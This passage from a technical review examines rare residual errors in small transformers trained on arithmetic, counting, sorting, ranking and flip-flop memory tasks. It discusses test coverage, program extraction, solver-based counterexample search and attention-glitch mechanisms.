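Most of the subtraction-only models missed the bar, some by a wide margin. In an earlier version, a ten-digit subtraction model with two layers made 6,672 errors in a million. A three-layer model trained on both operations made 295 errors on subtraction. Another three-layer model, which started with weights copied from an accurate addition model, made only 7, despite having fewer heads and training for fewer steps. The starting weights may therefore matter as well as data and depth, but this compares single runs. Copying the weights back in every 100 steps seems to have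 hurt accuracy. When Quirke and colleagues did this with all of the addition model's weights, a six-digit model made 3,120 errors on subtraction.

The bar is stricter than in most tests, but it applies to average accuracy. A model with nine errors in a million could have a true error rate of up to about 16 in a million (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For a model with no errors, the limit is 3 in a million by the rule of three.

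What the bar implies for cascades depends on how Quirke and colleagues drew the million questions, which they don't specify. The one-layer model's error rate suggests uniformly random questions, because a test with many added cascades should have caused far more errors. If the questions were random, a ten-digit adder could have a large gap and still pass:

| Shortest cascade the adder gets wrong | Expected errors in a million random ten-digit sums |
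|---|---|
| 3 sum-nine columns | 3,150 |
| 4 sum-nine columns | 270 |
| 5 sum-nine columns | 23 |
| 6 sum-nine columns | 2 |
| 9 sum-nine columns | 0.0005 |

On the million questions, an adder that failed on every cascade through six or more columns would make about two errors and pass easily. A six-digit subtraction model that always wrote −000000 when subtracting a number from itself would make about one error. The million questions therefore test ordinary sums and short cascades well but provide almost no evidence about the longest cascades, for which the handwritten tests matter more.

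A tester could also sample by type of cascade, defined by where it starts and how many columns it passes through. A ten-digit sum has 45 such types, so asking 1,000 questions of each would take 45,000 questions. If the model answered them all correctly, that would bound its failure rate on each type at 3 in 1,000. This bound is much looser than 3 in a million, but it would apply to every length of cascade.

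### Was it the data or the depth?

Quirke and colleagues tried several ways of lowering the loss before they settled on two layers. In the one-layer model, adding more cascades to the training data sped up training but did not lower the loss. Adding a fourth or fifth head did not help either. They also replaced the equals sign with the letters of the word "equals" to give the model more steps between the end of the question and the first answer digit, but this did not lower the loss. Two layers with two heads each did not lower it either. The smallest model that lowered it significantly had two layers with three heads each.

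If the test with "equals" used a one-layer model, its failure is unsurprising. Such a model cannot pass results from one position to the next, so it cannot make use of extra positions.

This strengthens the evidence from Quirke and Barez's enriched training data, which already suggested that the one-layer adder's failures were not caused by gaps in its training data. The counting program did have such a gap, since its training data included no examples with the answer seven.

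The deeper models may still have needed the added examples. A run of 40,000 steps with 64 questions per step uses 2.56 million questions. If these were all random, a five-digit addition run would include about 115 cascades that start in the units and pass through all four other columns. A ten-digit run would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of including even one full-length cascade, so the model would have to learn to handle long cascades from short ones. It might succeed, because TriAdd works the same way in every column. But a rule that checks only five or six columns would fit nearly all of the training data just as well.

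Quirke and colleagues write that enrichment lowered the loss, which contradicts their one-layer result unless they mean the deeper models. Their tables list each model's layers, heads, training steps and seed but not its mix of training data, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from enrichment. Training the same two-layer model on random questions and testing it on long cascades would settle this. The most defensible reading is that the one-layer adder needed a different architecture, and that enrichment probably matters more as the numbers get longer.

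The minus-zero error is more plausibly caused by too few training examples. Avoiding it requires only a fixed default sign for when the two numbers are equal, which happens about once per million questions in random six-digit data. Even so, comparing results before and after adding such examples, with the same model and seed, would be more convincing evidence than their rarity.

### Ten-digit addition with one layer

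A 2026 contest shows that depth is not always necessary. In AdderBoard, which the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, people compete to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It began when he gave the same task to two AI coding agents, which produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters (adjustable weights). By April 2026, the smallest trained model on the leaderboard had 62 parameters, and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10.

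All but one of the 19 trained entries have a single layer, and Papailiopoulos notes that one layer beats two when the number of parameters is the same. This need not contradict the result from Quirke and colleagues, because the contest lets people choose the format, including the order of the digits. With the units first, one sum and one threshold are enough to find each carry, however far it has travelled. If a column's digits are x and y and the model wrote z, then x + y − z is 9 or 10 when the column sends a carry, and 0 or −1 when it does not. The earlier adders therefore needed a second layer at least partly because they wrote the highest digit first.

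To qualify for AdderBoard, a model must correctly answer at least 99% of 10,000 random sums. The verification script also runs ten edge cases, such as the longest possible carry chains. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest, run by an investment firm, in which 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010 are enough. A model could therefore fail all ten edge cases and still qualify. A model that writes the highest digit first and ignores everything beyond the next three columns could also qualify, because it would fail on only about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums.

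Many entries score far above the required minimum, but even a model with a perfect score may fail on some long carry cascades. Only about three of the 10,000 random sums should contain a cascade through four or more sum-nine columns. A model that failed on cascades through five to eight columns, but handled the full-length ones among the edge cases, would still have about an 80% chance of a perfect score.

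One of the smallest entries comes from *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026; Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic), which describes a one-layer model with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 sums right. The April leaderboard still listed the project's earlier 67-parameter version. The write-up is inconsistent about how the model handles carries. Its introduction rules out reading them from earlier answer digits, but a later passage describes the 57-parameter model as doing so. The format allows this because the model writes the units digit first.

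The project's main claim about training data is that a carry-rich curriculum raised the share of successful seeds from about 10% to 100%. Under the old method, 30% of the training examples were carry-rich, and the program removed them once token accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then dropped, the program restored them, and the cycle repeated. Under the new method, 80% of the examples were carry-rich at first, and this share fell to zero on a fixed schedule.

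The 100% success rate comes from three successes in three runs, all with the 74-parameter model. If the true rate were still 10%, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,000, so the improvement is probably real. But three out of three is also compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the added carry-rich examples, because Zarechnev and Claude also changed the schedule and compared a 75-parameter model with a 74-parameter one. Zarechnev lists only one successful seed each for the 67- and 57-parameter models.

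The success rate also measures whether a seed learns the task at all, which is different from removing residual failures. In these runs, the share of fully correct answers stays near zero until the model suddenly learns to add. The carry-rich examples seem to help training find a working algorithm, much as they sped up training for Quirke and colleagues. The 57-parameter model made its jump at about step 44,000. By then, the published schedule, which runs from step 15,000 to step 45,000, had reduced the added carry-rich examples to only about 3% of its training examples.

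## Counting and ranking programs whose errors can be read in their code

Ablation and patching showed which parts of the adders handle carries, but left the MLP layers largely unexplained. If a transformer can be converted into ordinary code, anyone can step through that code on an input the model gets wrong. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 such transformers on nine small tasks, then read some of the resulting programs to find the causes of wrong answers.

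### From trained weights to Python

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced Transformer Programs, the restricted transformers that Lee and colleagues use. Each component of a Transformer Program writes to a separate slot, which works like a named variable in code, and reads only a few of these variables. In an ordinary transformer, by contrast, all components write to the same residual stream, where their signals can overlap.

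A categorical attention head copies a value from the closest position that matches a condition. A numerical head adds up values over all matching positions. If it matches equal symbols and adds 1 for each match, it counts how often each symbol occurs, so for the list 4, 1, 4 it outputs 2, 1 and 2. An MLP becomes a lookup table with one output for every combination of its inputs. Finally, a classifier scores each possible answer by adding up contributions from all the variables, and the program outputs the highest-scoring answer.

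Training adjusts parameters in small steps, but a head that may read only one variable can't shift gradually from one to another. During training, the model therefore uses weighted mixtures of the options. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the model spreads the weights. The temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over the run, so one option gradually comes to dominate each mixture. The conversion to code keeps only the option with the largest weight. Lee and colleagues call the model with mixtures soft and the model with single choices hard. The Python program should compute exactly what the hard model computes.

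### Seven 4s and no label for seven

In the counting task, which these papers call histogram, Lee and colleagues' program with the perfect test score answers six when it gets seven 4s. Friedman and colleagues also reported 100% accuracy on held-out lists. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated that experiment in *Learning Transformer Programs even better* and got 100% even with the smallest configuration they tried.

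Given a list of seven 4s, a numerical head in the code matches each 4 with every 4 and outputs 7, but the classifier has no score for the missing label. The program therefore gets all six lists of seven equal symbols wrong, whatever its other components compute.

By a rough calculation, most training sets lack a label. Only 6 of the 335,922 possible lists consist of seven equal symbols. Friedman and colleagues' recipe generates 20,000 distinct lists and uses 16,000 of them for training. If every list is equally likely, a training set contains 0.29 of these six lists on average, and about 75% of training sets contain none. If the generator first picks a length at random and then fills in the symbols, it produces fewer lists of seven, and about 88% of training sets contain none. A test of 2,000 lists from the same source has less than a 4% chance of including an input that would reveal the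 problem.

Someone reading the code can find the error without relying on luck. Lists of up to seven symbols can require any answer from one to seven, so the reader only has to compare this range with the program's labels.

### Checking a repair on every input

The counting model with 42 failures has the same architecture as this program but a different seed. It also gets all six lists of seven equal symbols wrong. Its other 36 failures are among the 216 lists in which the most common symbol occurs six times. The model had a label for six, so a missing label can't explain those errors. By the same calculation as above, its training set would have contained only about five to ten of the 216 lists, which may have been too few for the model to learn to answer six reliably.

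Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that 45% of examples came from a generator of high counts. In 60% of these examples, all symbols were the same, and in the rest, one symbol filled at least half of the list. They retrained the model with five seeds and ran each new model on all 335,922 lists, and none made an error. One of the five seeds was the one used for the model with 42 failures, so the comparison before and after enrichment keeps the architecture and seed fixed. This is stronger evidence that the training data caused the failures than the adder studies provide.

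For this seed, Lee and colleagues also traced how the retrained program arrives at the answer seven when it gets seven 4s. The table shows the scores at the first position:

| Contribution to the score | Answer six | Answer seven |
|---|---|---|
| The count (7) | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| The sum of the counts at all seven positions (49) | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

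The count alone still favours six, and the program gets the right answer only because the sum of the counts favours seven by a larger margin. The original programs already contained both operations and counted correctly. Enrichment only added a label and changed how the classifier weighs the counts. The retrained program would fail again on eight equal symbols because it has no label for eight.

Enrichment worked much less well for sorting. Models trained on ordinary data failed on 4 to 20 of the 19,530 lists of up to six symbols from an alphabet of five. A typical error was to sort six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Lee and colleagues added high-count lists as before, and all five retrained models sorted the lists of six equal symbols correctly. But the average number of failures over the whole domain rose from 11 to 48, an increase that testing only the targeted inputs would have missed.

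They suspected that the repeated hard examples had displaced too many different ordinary ones. They therefore tried a mixture that kept a varied set of ordinary lists and added both high-count lists and lists similar to earlier failures. Each number below is one retrained model's count of failures on all 19,530 lists:

| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
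| Ordinary | 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% high counts | 76 | 47 | 33 | 34 | 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% high counts | 579 | 128 | 397 | 29 | 16 | 229.8 |
| Varied lists, 30% hard cases | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 15.0 |
| Varied lists, 50% hard cases | 1 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 11.6 |

The 30% mixture produced one model with no failures. It reduced failures for three of the five seeds but raised them from 13 to 68 for another, so the average was worse than with ordinary data. The model with no failures was also the best of about 30 retraining runs using six recipes. Lee and colleagues therefore do not claim to have a reliable repair for sorting.

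### A correct count and a wrong rank

In the ranking task, the program has to list each distinct symbol once, from most to least frequent, and put the symbol that occurred first ahead in a tie. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer is 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues compared a program trained on ordinary data with one trained on enriched data, and both get the second place wrong. These are the classifier's scores for that place:

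| Candidate for second place | Original program | Enriched program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.158 | 6.733 |
| 1 | 10.887 | **13.771** |
| 2 | 3.830 | −11.908 |
| 3 (correct) | 7.310 | 9.036 |
| 4 | **14.353** | 13.766 |
| 5 | −8.655 | −21.472 |

The original program outputs 4, which belongs in first place. The enriched program outputs 1, which belongs in third place and scores less than 0.005 above 4. The correct answer has the third-highest score in both programs, about 7.0 points below the top score in the original and 4.7 below it in the enriched one.

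Lee and colleagues separated the contributions of individual counts from the rest of the scores. In the examples they traced, both programs count correctly, but the counts add to the score of a wrong answer. This mistake is easy to make because a high count is evidence for a symbol in first place and against it in second, so a program has to combine each count with the place it is filling and the counts of the other symbols. A trained lookup table in Friedman and colleagues' design takes only two variables as input. Lee and colleagues built a correct two-layer ranking program by hand, but it needs a much larger lookup table, whose size grows roughly as N^V for lists of length N and an alphabet of V symbols. For N = 8 and V = 6, the table would have about 260,000 entries.

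Comparing the two programs can't isolate the effect of the added examples, because the enriched program also had a different seed, 100,000 requested training examples instead of 20,000, larger variables, and no lists shorter than three symbols. The amount of data alone can have a large effect. In a separate comparison with smaller ranking models, raising the number of ordinary examples requested from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered average token accuracy from 81.8% to 69.2%, and all five seeds with the larger request did worse than all five with the smaller one. The enrichment also targeted lists in which at least three symbols tie for the highest count, but 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 has no ties.

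The tracing has limits too. Each program has 96 attention heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of Python, and Lee and colleagues did not recover a full ranking algorithm from either. A count can also affect the answer through later components, so its direct contribution to the score is only part of its effect. Oosterlaar and colleagues had already found a 300-line sorting program hard to follow. Newer methods are designed to produce shorter programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) look for a small program that is enough to reproduce the behaviour of an ordinary trained transformer. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses a different restricted architecture to recover compact formulas.

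### Searching for counterexamples with a solver

Tracing an error requires an input that causes it. Lee and colleagues searched for such inputs with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. A separate tool reconstructs the hard model from its weights and writes its attention choices, lookup tables and classifier scores as constraints. Further constraints require the input to be legal at a given length and the output to break the task's rule. Any solution the solver finds is a candidate counterexample.

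Lee and colleagues run every candidate input through the extracted Python program before counting it as a failure. The constraints and the Python code are separate translations of the same model, so a mistake in the constraints could produce an input that the program answers correctly. In that case, the search excludes the input and starts again, up to twenty times. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no legal input of that length breaks the encoded rule. This result depends on the encoding being accurate. For ranking, the encoded rule left out the order of tied symbols, so a proof of no solution would not have shown that a program ranks correctly. If the search runs out of time, it remains unknown whether a failing input exists.

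The main obstacle was the solver's running time. In one task, double histogram, the program must output, for each symbol in a list, how many distinct symbols occur as often as that one. At length seven, which includes a start token and six symbols, the solver took about 100 minutes to check one program for all 46,656 possible lists. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the program itself on all 279,936 lists of seven symbols and found no errors.

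For domains this small, exhaustive evaluation is the better method. A solver is more useful when there are too many inputs to run. The task with two types of brackets has about a billion possible inputs (4¹⁵), and the solver found a confirmed error in one bracket program. It reached its time limit on another, although ordinary testing had already shown that the program makes errors. Finding one counterexample can be much easier than proving that none exists.

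Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, report much faster checks for C-RASP, a small language based on counting that describes what transformers can compute. They translate a C-RASP program into a language for which efficient checking tools already exist. Learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark program, and a successful check covers inputs of every length. But they found their programs by searching directly over C-RASP code, and they know of no practical way to translate a trained transformer into C-RASP, so these faster checks don't extend to the models that Lee and colleagues checked.

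### Results on all nine tasks

The table shows the best selected result for each task after all the changes to training. In the bracket tasks, the model reads fifteen brackets and outputs after each one whether the sequence so far is balanced, could still become balanced, or is invalid. One of the two addition tasks puts a letter before each digit to mark its place.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Result of the search for errors |
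|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100% | 100% | None on lists of up to 7 symbols |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | None on lists of up to 6 symbols |
| Double histogram | 100% | 100% | None on lists of up to 7 symbols |
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.79% | Fails on a list of 3 symbols |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | Fails at 15 brackets |
| Brackets, two types | 99.54% | 96.50% | Fails at 15 brackets |
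| Addition with letters | 97.84% | 84.22% | Fails on 9 + 99 |
| Addition | 94.09% | 76.30% | Fails on one-digit sums |
| Ranking | 86.18% | 57.60% | Fails on a list of 2 symbols |

The ranking scores come from a soft model tested on the enriched mix of inputs, so the rise in sequence accuracy from 16.45% to 57.60% is partly due to the different test. At 57.60%, the model has not learned the task, so its errors are not failures that remain after learning. The same is true of addition. Reversal is closer to the pattern seen in the adders, because accuracy is high but the program fails on a very short input, reversing 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3.

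The programs make more than one kind of addition error. For 19 + 22, the program answers 31, which looks like a lost carry. For 9 + 99, the program with letters answers 107, an error in the units digit, which no carry affects.

The data generator that Lee and colleagues inherited for addition limited the second number to one digit, although the task allowed two. A test set from the same generator would never have exposed this gap, but they corrected it before training. With the final recipe, missing sums can't be the main cause of the model's errors. Only about 10,000 sums of one- and two-digit numbers exist, and the recipe calls for 50,000 examples, allows repeats and doesn't keep test sums out of training. If 40,000 of the examples go to training, well over 90% of the test sums should also occur there. The model still gets 24% of the test sums wrong, so most of its errors must be on sums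 that it trained on.

### Accuracy lost when choices become discrete

Part of the remaining error comes from replacing soft choices with hard ones. While a head reads a mixture of variables, later components adapt to that mixture. When the head then reads only one variable, those components receive different information and may work less well.

One addition model reached a sequence accuracy of 90.50% in its soft form after 71 passes through the data, but the program that Lee and colleagues extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% of answers right. Training the soft model further while lowering the temperature gave a final accuracy of 56.12%, still 34 points below the peak.

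The loss also varies greatly between seeds. On double histogram, all five enriched models exceeded 99.89% accuracy in their soft form, but their final sequence accuracies were 32%, 92%, 77%, 97% and 100%. The perfect score in the table comes from the last of these models, so training can produce a correct program but may not usually do so. Among the original addition models, three of the five seeds with the selected configuration had a sequence accuracy of zero.

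Friedman and colleagues had tested whether such failures come from the architecture or from training. Their task was to reverse lists of up to 16 symbols, for which they could write a correct two-layer program. Models trained from random weights reached a token accuracy of only about 24% in all three runs. When they set the attention heads and the choice of MLP input variables by hand to match the correct program and trained the rest, accuracy was 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in the third. When they also left the second head's matching rule to training, accuracy fell to between 18% and 41%. The architecture can therefore represent the solution, but training rarely finds the right attention patterns.

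Extra layers did not solve the problem for brackets, although they had helped with addition in ordinary transformers. Lee and colleagues also trained six-layer models, because their hand-built bracket programs have six layers. With one type of bracket, the best of five six-layer models reached a sequence accuracy of 97.55%, below the 98.60% of the best four-layer model. With two types, the best reached 96.50%, slightly above the 95.75% of the best two-layer model, but the other four scored between 81.90% and 91.70%.

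## One-bit memory tasks and attention that reads the wrong position

Exhaustive evaluation and solvers work only for short inputs. For longer inputs, a tester can change how often each kind of input appears in the test. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used this method to make the first large measurement of rare errors in transformers. They trained 10,625 transformers on a task that only requires remembering one bit, and found no setting that reliably removed the errors.

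### Write, read and ignore

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. In flip-flop language modelling, the input is a string of instructions, each with a bit after it. Write (w) stores its bit. Ignore (i) comes with a random bit that has no effect. After read (r), the model has to produce the stored bit, which is the one that came with the latest write. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read. The string w 1 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 i 1 r 0 works like this:

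| Instruction | Bit | Stored bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| write | 1 | 1 |
| ignore | 0 | 1 |
| read | 1 (the model's answer) | 1 |
| write | 0 | 0 |
| ignore | 1 | 0 |
| ignore | 1 | 0 |
| read | 0 (the model's answer) | 0 |

A model that copied the bit just before each read would get both answers wrong. Liu and colleagues scored only the bits after reads, since all the others are random.

They also showed by construction that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can do the task. The first layer marks each bit that comes right after a write. The head in the second layer attends to the latest marked bit and copies it. If a model with at least two layers makes errors, it has therefore failed to learn something its architecture can express.

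### Making rare strings common

Each string has 512 tokens, or 256 instructions with their bits. In training, 80% of instructions are ignores, and the rest are half writes and half reads. Liu and colleagues tested the models on strings from this distribution and from two others, a sparse one with 98% ignores and a dense one with 10%. All three distributions can produce exactly the same strings, but with very different probabilities:

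| | Training | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ignores | 80% | 98% | 10% |
| Share of writes | 10% | 1% | 45% |
| Average number of writes per string | 26 | 3.5 | 115 |
| Chance of no write in 100 given instructions | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| Chance of no ignore in 10 given instructions | 1 in 10 million | practically zero | 35% |

The fourth row follows from the share of instructions that are writes. In training, each instruction has a 0.9 probability of not being a write, so the probability of 100 in a row without a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. In the sparse test, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, nearly 14,000 times higher.

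The ordinary test had 1,000 strings with 26,508 reads. A test of this kind would contain, on average, only about 0.4 reads that come after 100 instructions without a write, so a model that always failed on such reads would still have about a 65% chance of making no errors. The sparse test had 100,000 strings with 353,875 reads, and about 93,000 of those should come after such a gap.

The training run used 160,000 strings, which should include about 70 reads of this kind. However, the bit after an earlier read is also the stored bit, so a model could copy it from there instead of from the write. For such a model, the hard case is a read after 100 ignores in a row. The chance of this in training is 0.8¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 5 billion, so the training data almost certainly had no examples, while the sparse test should have about 34,000.

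### Errors at both extremes

The baseline model has six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million weights. Apart from a few runs that had not finished learning, the trained models made no errors on the ordinary test. On the other two tests, the baseline made errors on both sparse and dense strings, and the error rates varied widely between seeds. They also rose and fell within a training run, even while performance on the ordinary test stayed flat. Liu and colleagues combined five sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data and found that both the weights and the ordering affected the errors.

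An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older, recurrent design that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. One with a single layer and 133,000 weights, trained on a twentieth as many strings as the transformers, made no errors on the sparse or dense tests in any of 100 runs. By the rule of three, one can be 95% confident that at most 3% of seeds would produce an LSTM that fails these tests. The ordinary training data therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, so gaps in training coverage can't fully explain the transformers' errors.

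Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches. The term covers any case where a task requires exact retrieval of an item and a trained attention-based network fails to do it. They also found such errors in language models with up to 20 billion parameters. In an English version of the task, Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats a banana or an apple, and the model has to say whether the light is on. Larger models tended to do better, but all of them got worse as the strings got longer.

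### Rare strings in the training data

Enriching the training data with sparse and dense strings helped the transformers far more than any other change Liu and colleagues tried. They trained the baseline model on equal shares of ordinary, sparse and dense strings, and 6 of 25 runs made no errors on any of the three tests. (The share of ignores in the ordinary strings is 90% in the main text but 80% in the appendix.) For each of these six models, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 100,000 for sparse strings. The bound for dense strings is looser, at 1 in 1,000, because that test had only 3,000 strings.

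The other 19 runs still produced models with errors, so the paper's concluding statement that this kind of training works perfectly is too strong. Enrichment also turns the sparse and dense tests into ordinary held-out tests, because the training data now includes sparse and dense strings. A model that passes them could still fail on inputs that remain rare, such as a long sparse stretch followed by a dense one. Even so, the improvement was large, whereas changing the data mix did not help on the Collatz task.

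Other changes had smaller or less consistent effects. Training for three or ten times as long, with or without new strings, reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. Changing the number of layers, the number of heads or the size of the vectors had no consistent effect. Regularisation (constraints on training meant to help the model generalise) sometimes helped a lot. For example, randomly dropping half of the embedding values during training cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Fixed position encodings, which mark where each token is, were the most helpful on dense strings. Liu and colleagues found it extremely difficult to reduce both kinds of error reliably with the same setting.

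### Do the models only look at recent tokens?

The results conflict with perhaps the simplest explanation, that the transformers use only the last few tokens and guess when these don't include the stored bit. This would explain why long gaps are hard, but the models also fail on dense strings, where the latest write is within five instructions of the read about 95% of the time. They also get most reads on sparse strings right. In two thirds of cases, the last 20 instructions before a sparse read contain neither a write nor another read, so a model that used only those instructions would have to guess, and would get about a third of all sparse reads wrong. Liu and colleagues also found errors at many different distances from the last write or read.

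The explanation fits one-layer models better. *PaTH Attention* (2025) reports results for a one-layer transformer with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes the distance between tokens. Its error rate was 6.9% on ordinary strings, 40.3% on sparse ones and 0.01% on dense ones. If the training strings had the usual 80% ignores, a model that used only the last nine instructions would have error rates of 6.7%, 41.7% and almost zero. The match is close, but three numbers cannot establish a mechanism. The model had not learned the ordinary task, so these are not residual failures. With only one layer, it could not first mark the bits that follow a write and then find the latest marked bit.

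PaTH, the encoding proposed in that paper, makes the relation between two positions depend on the tokens between them. A one-layer model with PaTH made no errors on ordinary or dense strings and had an error rate of 0.0001% on sparse ones.

### When attention spreads too thin

Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the errors of deeper models, and both concern how an attention head divides its attention. The head scores each position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are T positions and the correct one scores D higher than each of the others, its weight is e^D / (e^D + T − 1).

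For a lead of D = 5, e^D is about 148.4. With 16 positions, the correct one gets 148.4 / 163.4, or 91%, of the attention. With 512 positions, the same lead gives it 148.4 / 659.4, or 23%. To keep 90% of the attention among 512 positions, the head would need a lead of about 8.4. The size of the model's parameters limits the lead, so attention always spreads out in a long enough string, an effect called attention dilution.

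Length alone can't explain the test errors, because the ordinary test strings were just as long as the sparse and dense ones. Dilution is harmless if the extra weight goes to positions whose content the head discards, so a head that discards everything except writes is affected only by the number of writes, as Liu and colleagues point out. If the latest write has a lead of 5, it gets 86% of the weight among the 26 writes of an average training string, but only 57% among the 115 of an average dense string. With a slightly smaller lead, the older writes in the dense string could together outweigh it. Dilution is therefore a plausible cause of errors on dense strings. It explains errors on sparse strings less well, because they have only three or four writes on average, unless the head also picks up some of the ignored bits.

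### When attention settles on the wrong write

Liu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalised spreading attention over many positions. The heads became much more selective, and errors on sparse strings fell, but some remained, which suggests that dilution was not the only problem.

Sharpening increases the differences between scores without correcting their order. If an old write scores 0.5 points higher than the latest one, it gets 62% of the weight that the two share. Sharpening that multiplies all scores by ten raises this share to 99%, so the head is almost certain to copy the wrong bit.

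Liu and colleagues found a one-layer model, trained on a simplified version of the task, whose attention head attended to a write at the start of the string instead of the latest one. They suggest that training may favour early positions because each token in this kind of transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so more positions can attend to an early write than to a late one. In another model, attention was correct near the start of a long string but later drifted to recent tokens that contained no useful information.

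In a one-layer model whose position encoding grows in proportion to position, the attention score from position i to position j includes a term proportional to i × j. If the coefficient of this term is positive, a recent token with no useful content will outscore a write at the start of a long enough string. If it is negative, an old write will eventually outscore the latest one. Only a coefficient of exactly zero works at every length, and training may not reach it. This proof concerns strings of unlimited length, so it suggests that the positional term could cause errors at 512 tokens but does not prove that it does.

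### Content against position

To find the latest write, a head has to combine content (whether a token is a write) with position (whether it is the most recent one). Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRA* that standard attention makes these two compete. A strong preference for recent tokens helps the head pick the latest of many writes, but it also raises the scores of ignored tokens between a distant write and the read. With a weak preference, the head can find the distant write but has trouble choosing among many nearby ones.

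They tested nine versions of a four-layer transformer, each with four seeds. All of them got every ordinary string right. The table shows the average share of strings in which six of the versions got every read right:

| How the model represents position | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| A learned vector for each position | 27.4% | 90.6% |
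| RoPE | 100% | 72.8% |
| Forget gate (favours recent tokens) | 100% | 93.4% |
| Contextual position encoding | 100% | 95.1% |
| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% |

The first and third rows show the conflict most clearly, since each model is almost perfect on one test and much worse on the other. The 0.15% in the first row exaggerates the difference, though. A dense string has about 115 reads, so if errors were independent, an error rate of 5% or 6% per read would be enough to produce that score. Results also varied by seed. One version not in the table averaged 41% on dense strings with a standard deviation of 47 points, so some seeds must have done very well while others failed almost completely.

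Opper and colleagues designed TRA. It first gives zero weight to every position whose content score is zero or lower. It then measures distance by counting only the remaining positions, and favours the nearest. A write 200 tokens back counts as the nearest candidate if everything after it is irrelevant. This addresses both dilution and the conflict with position. Opper and colleagues believe that TRA is the first transformer to solve the whole benchmark. All four seeds succeeded, but this is compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%.

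*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with the latest write. It argues that transformers with ordinary attention and fixed numerical precision cannot locate that write, and that encodings that favour recent tokens may partly compensate. The two-layer construction by Liu and colleagues does not contradict this result, because it includes position numbers and its attention scores must grow with the length of the string. The forget gate in the table favours recent tokens but still fails on some sparse strings.

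### Later versions of the task

Recurrent models can make errors too. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026) trained very small models using Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, on flip-flop strings of up to 50 tokens. On strings of 51 to 100 tokens, accuracy was 96.25% with one layer and 99.05% with two. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, tested no strings longer than those in training.

Zhou then added an undo instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the bit before it. The two-layer model got 98.55% of ordinary strings right. The stress test used strings with eleven writes in a row, ten undos, a stretch of ignores and a read. These strings were no longer than the training strings, but accuracy fell to 41.10%, which is worse than guessing. Zhou proposes that the model had learned to flip the current bit at each undo instead of recalling the earlier one. This can't be the full explanation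 if the written bits were random, because ten flips would return the last written bit, which would be correct half the time.

Flip-flops have since become a standard test for new architectures. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compare 24 designs on 16 small tasks, including flip-flops. Their version leaves the answers to earlier reads out of the input, so a model can't copy the bit from there. However, they count a task as solved at 90% accuracy, which a model with frequent attention glitches could easily reach.

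### Do small errors add up over a long input?

The noise-accumulation account of Raju and Netrapalli, in which small attention errors add up, offers a different explanation. Their formula for the accuracy a of a large language model on a task of length c is:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The formula models the largest error during an answer as a vector with q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation proportional to c. The answer is right if the vector's length stays below a threshold. The parameter r measures the noise relative to this threshold, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one.

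For q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost exactly 100% at length 20, 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with about 200 prompts at each length. They fitted r and q separately for each model and task. The formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, and it fitted that model too when the prompt specified a step-by-step method for adding. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without these instructions, the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

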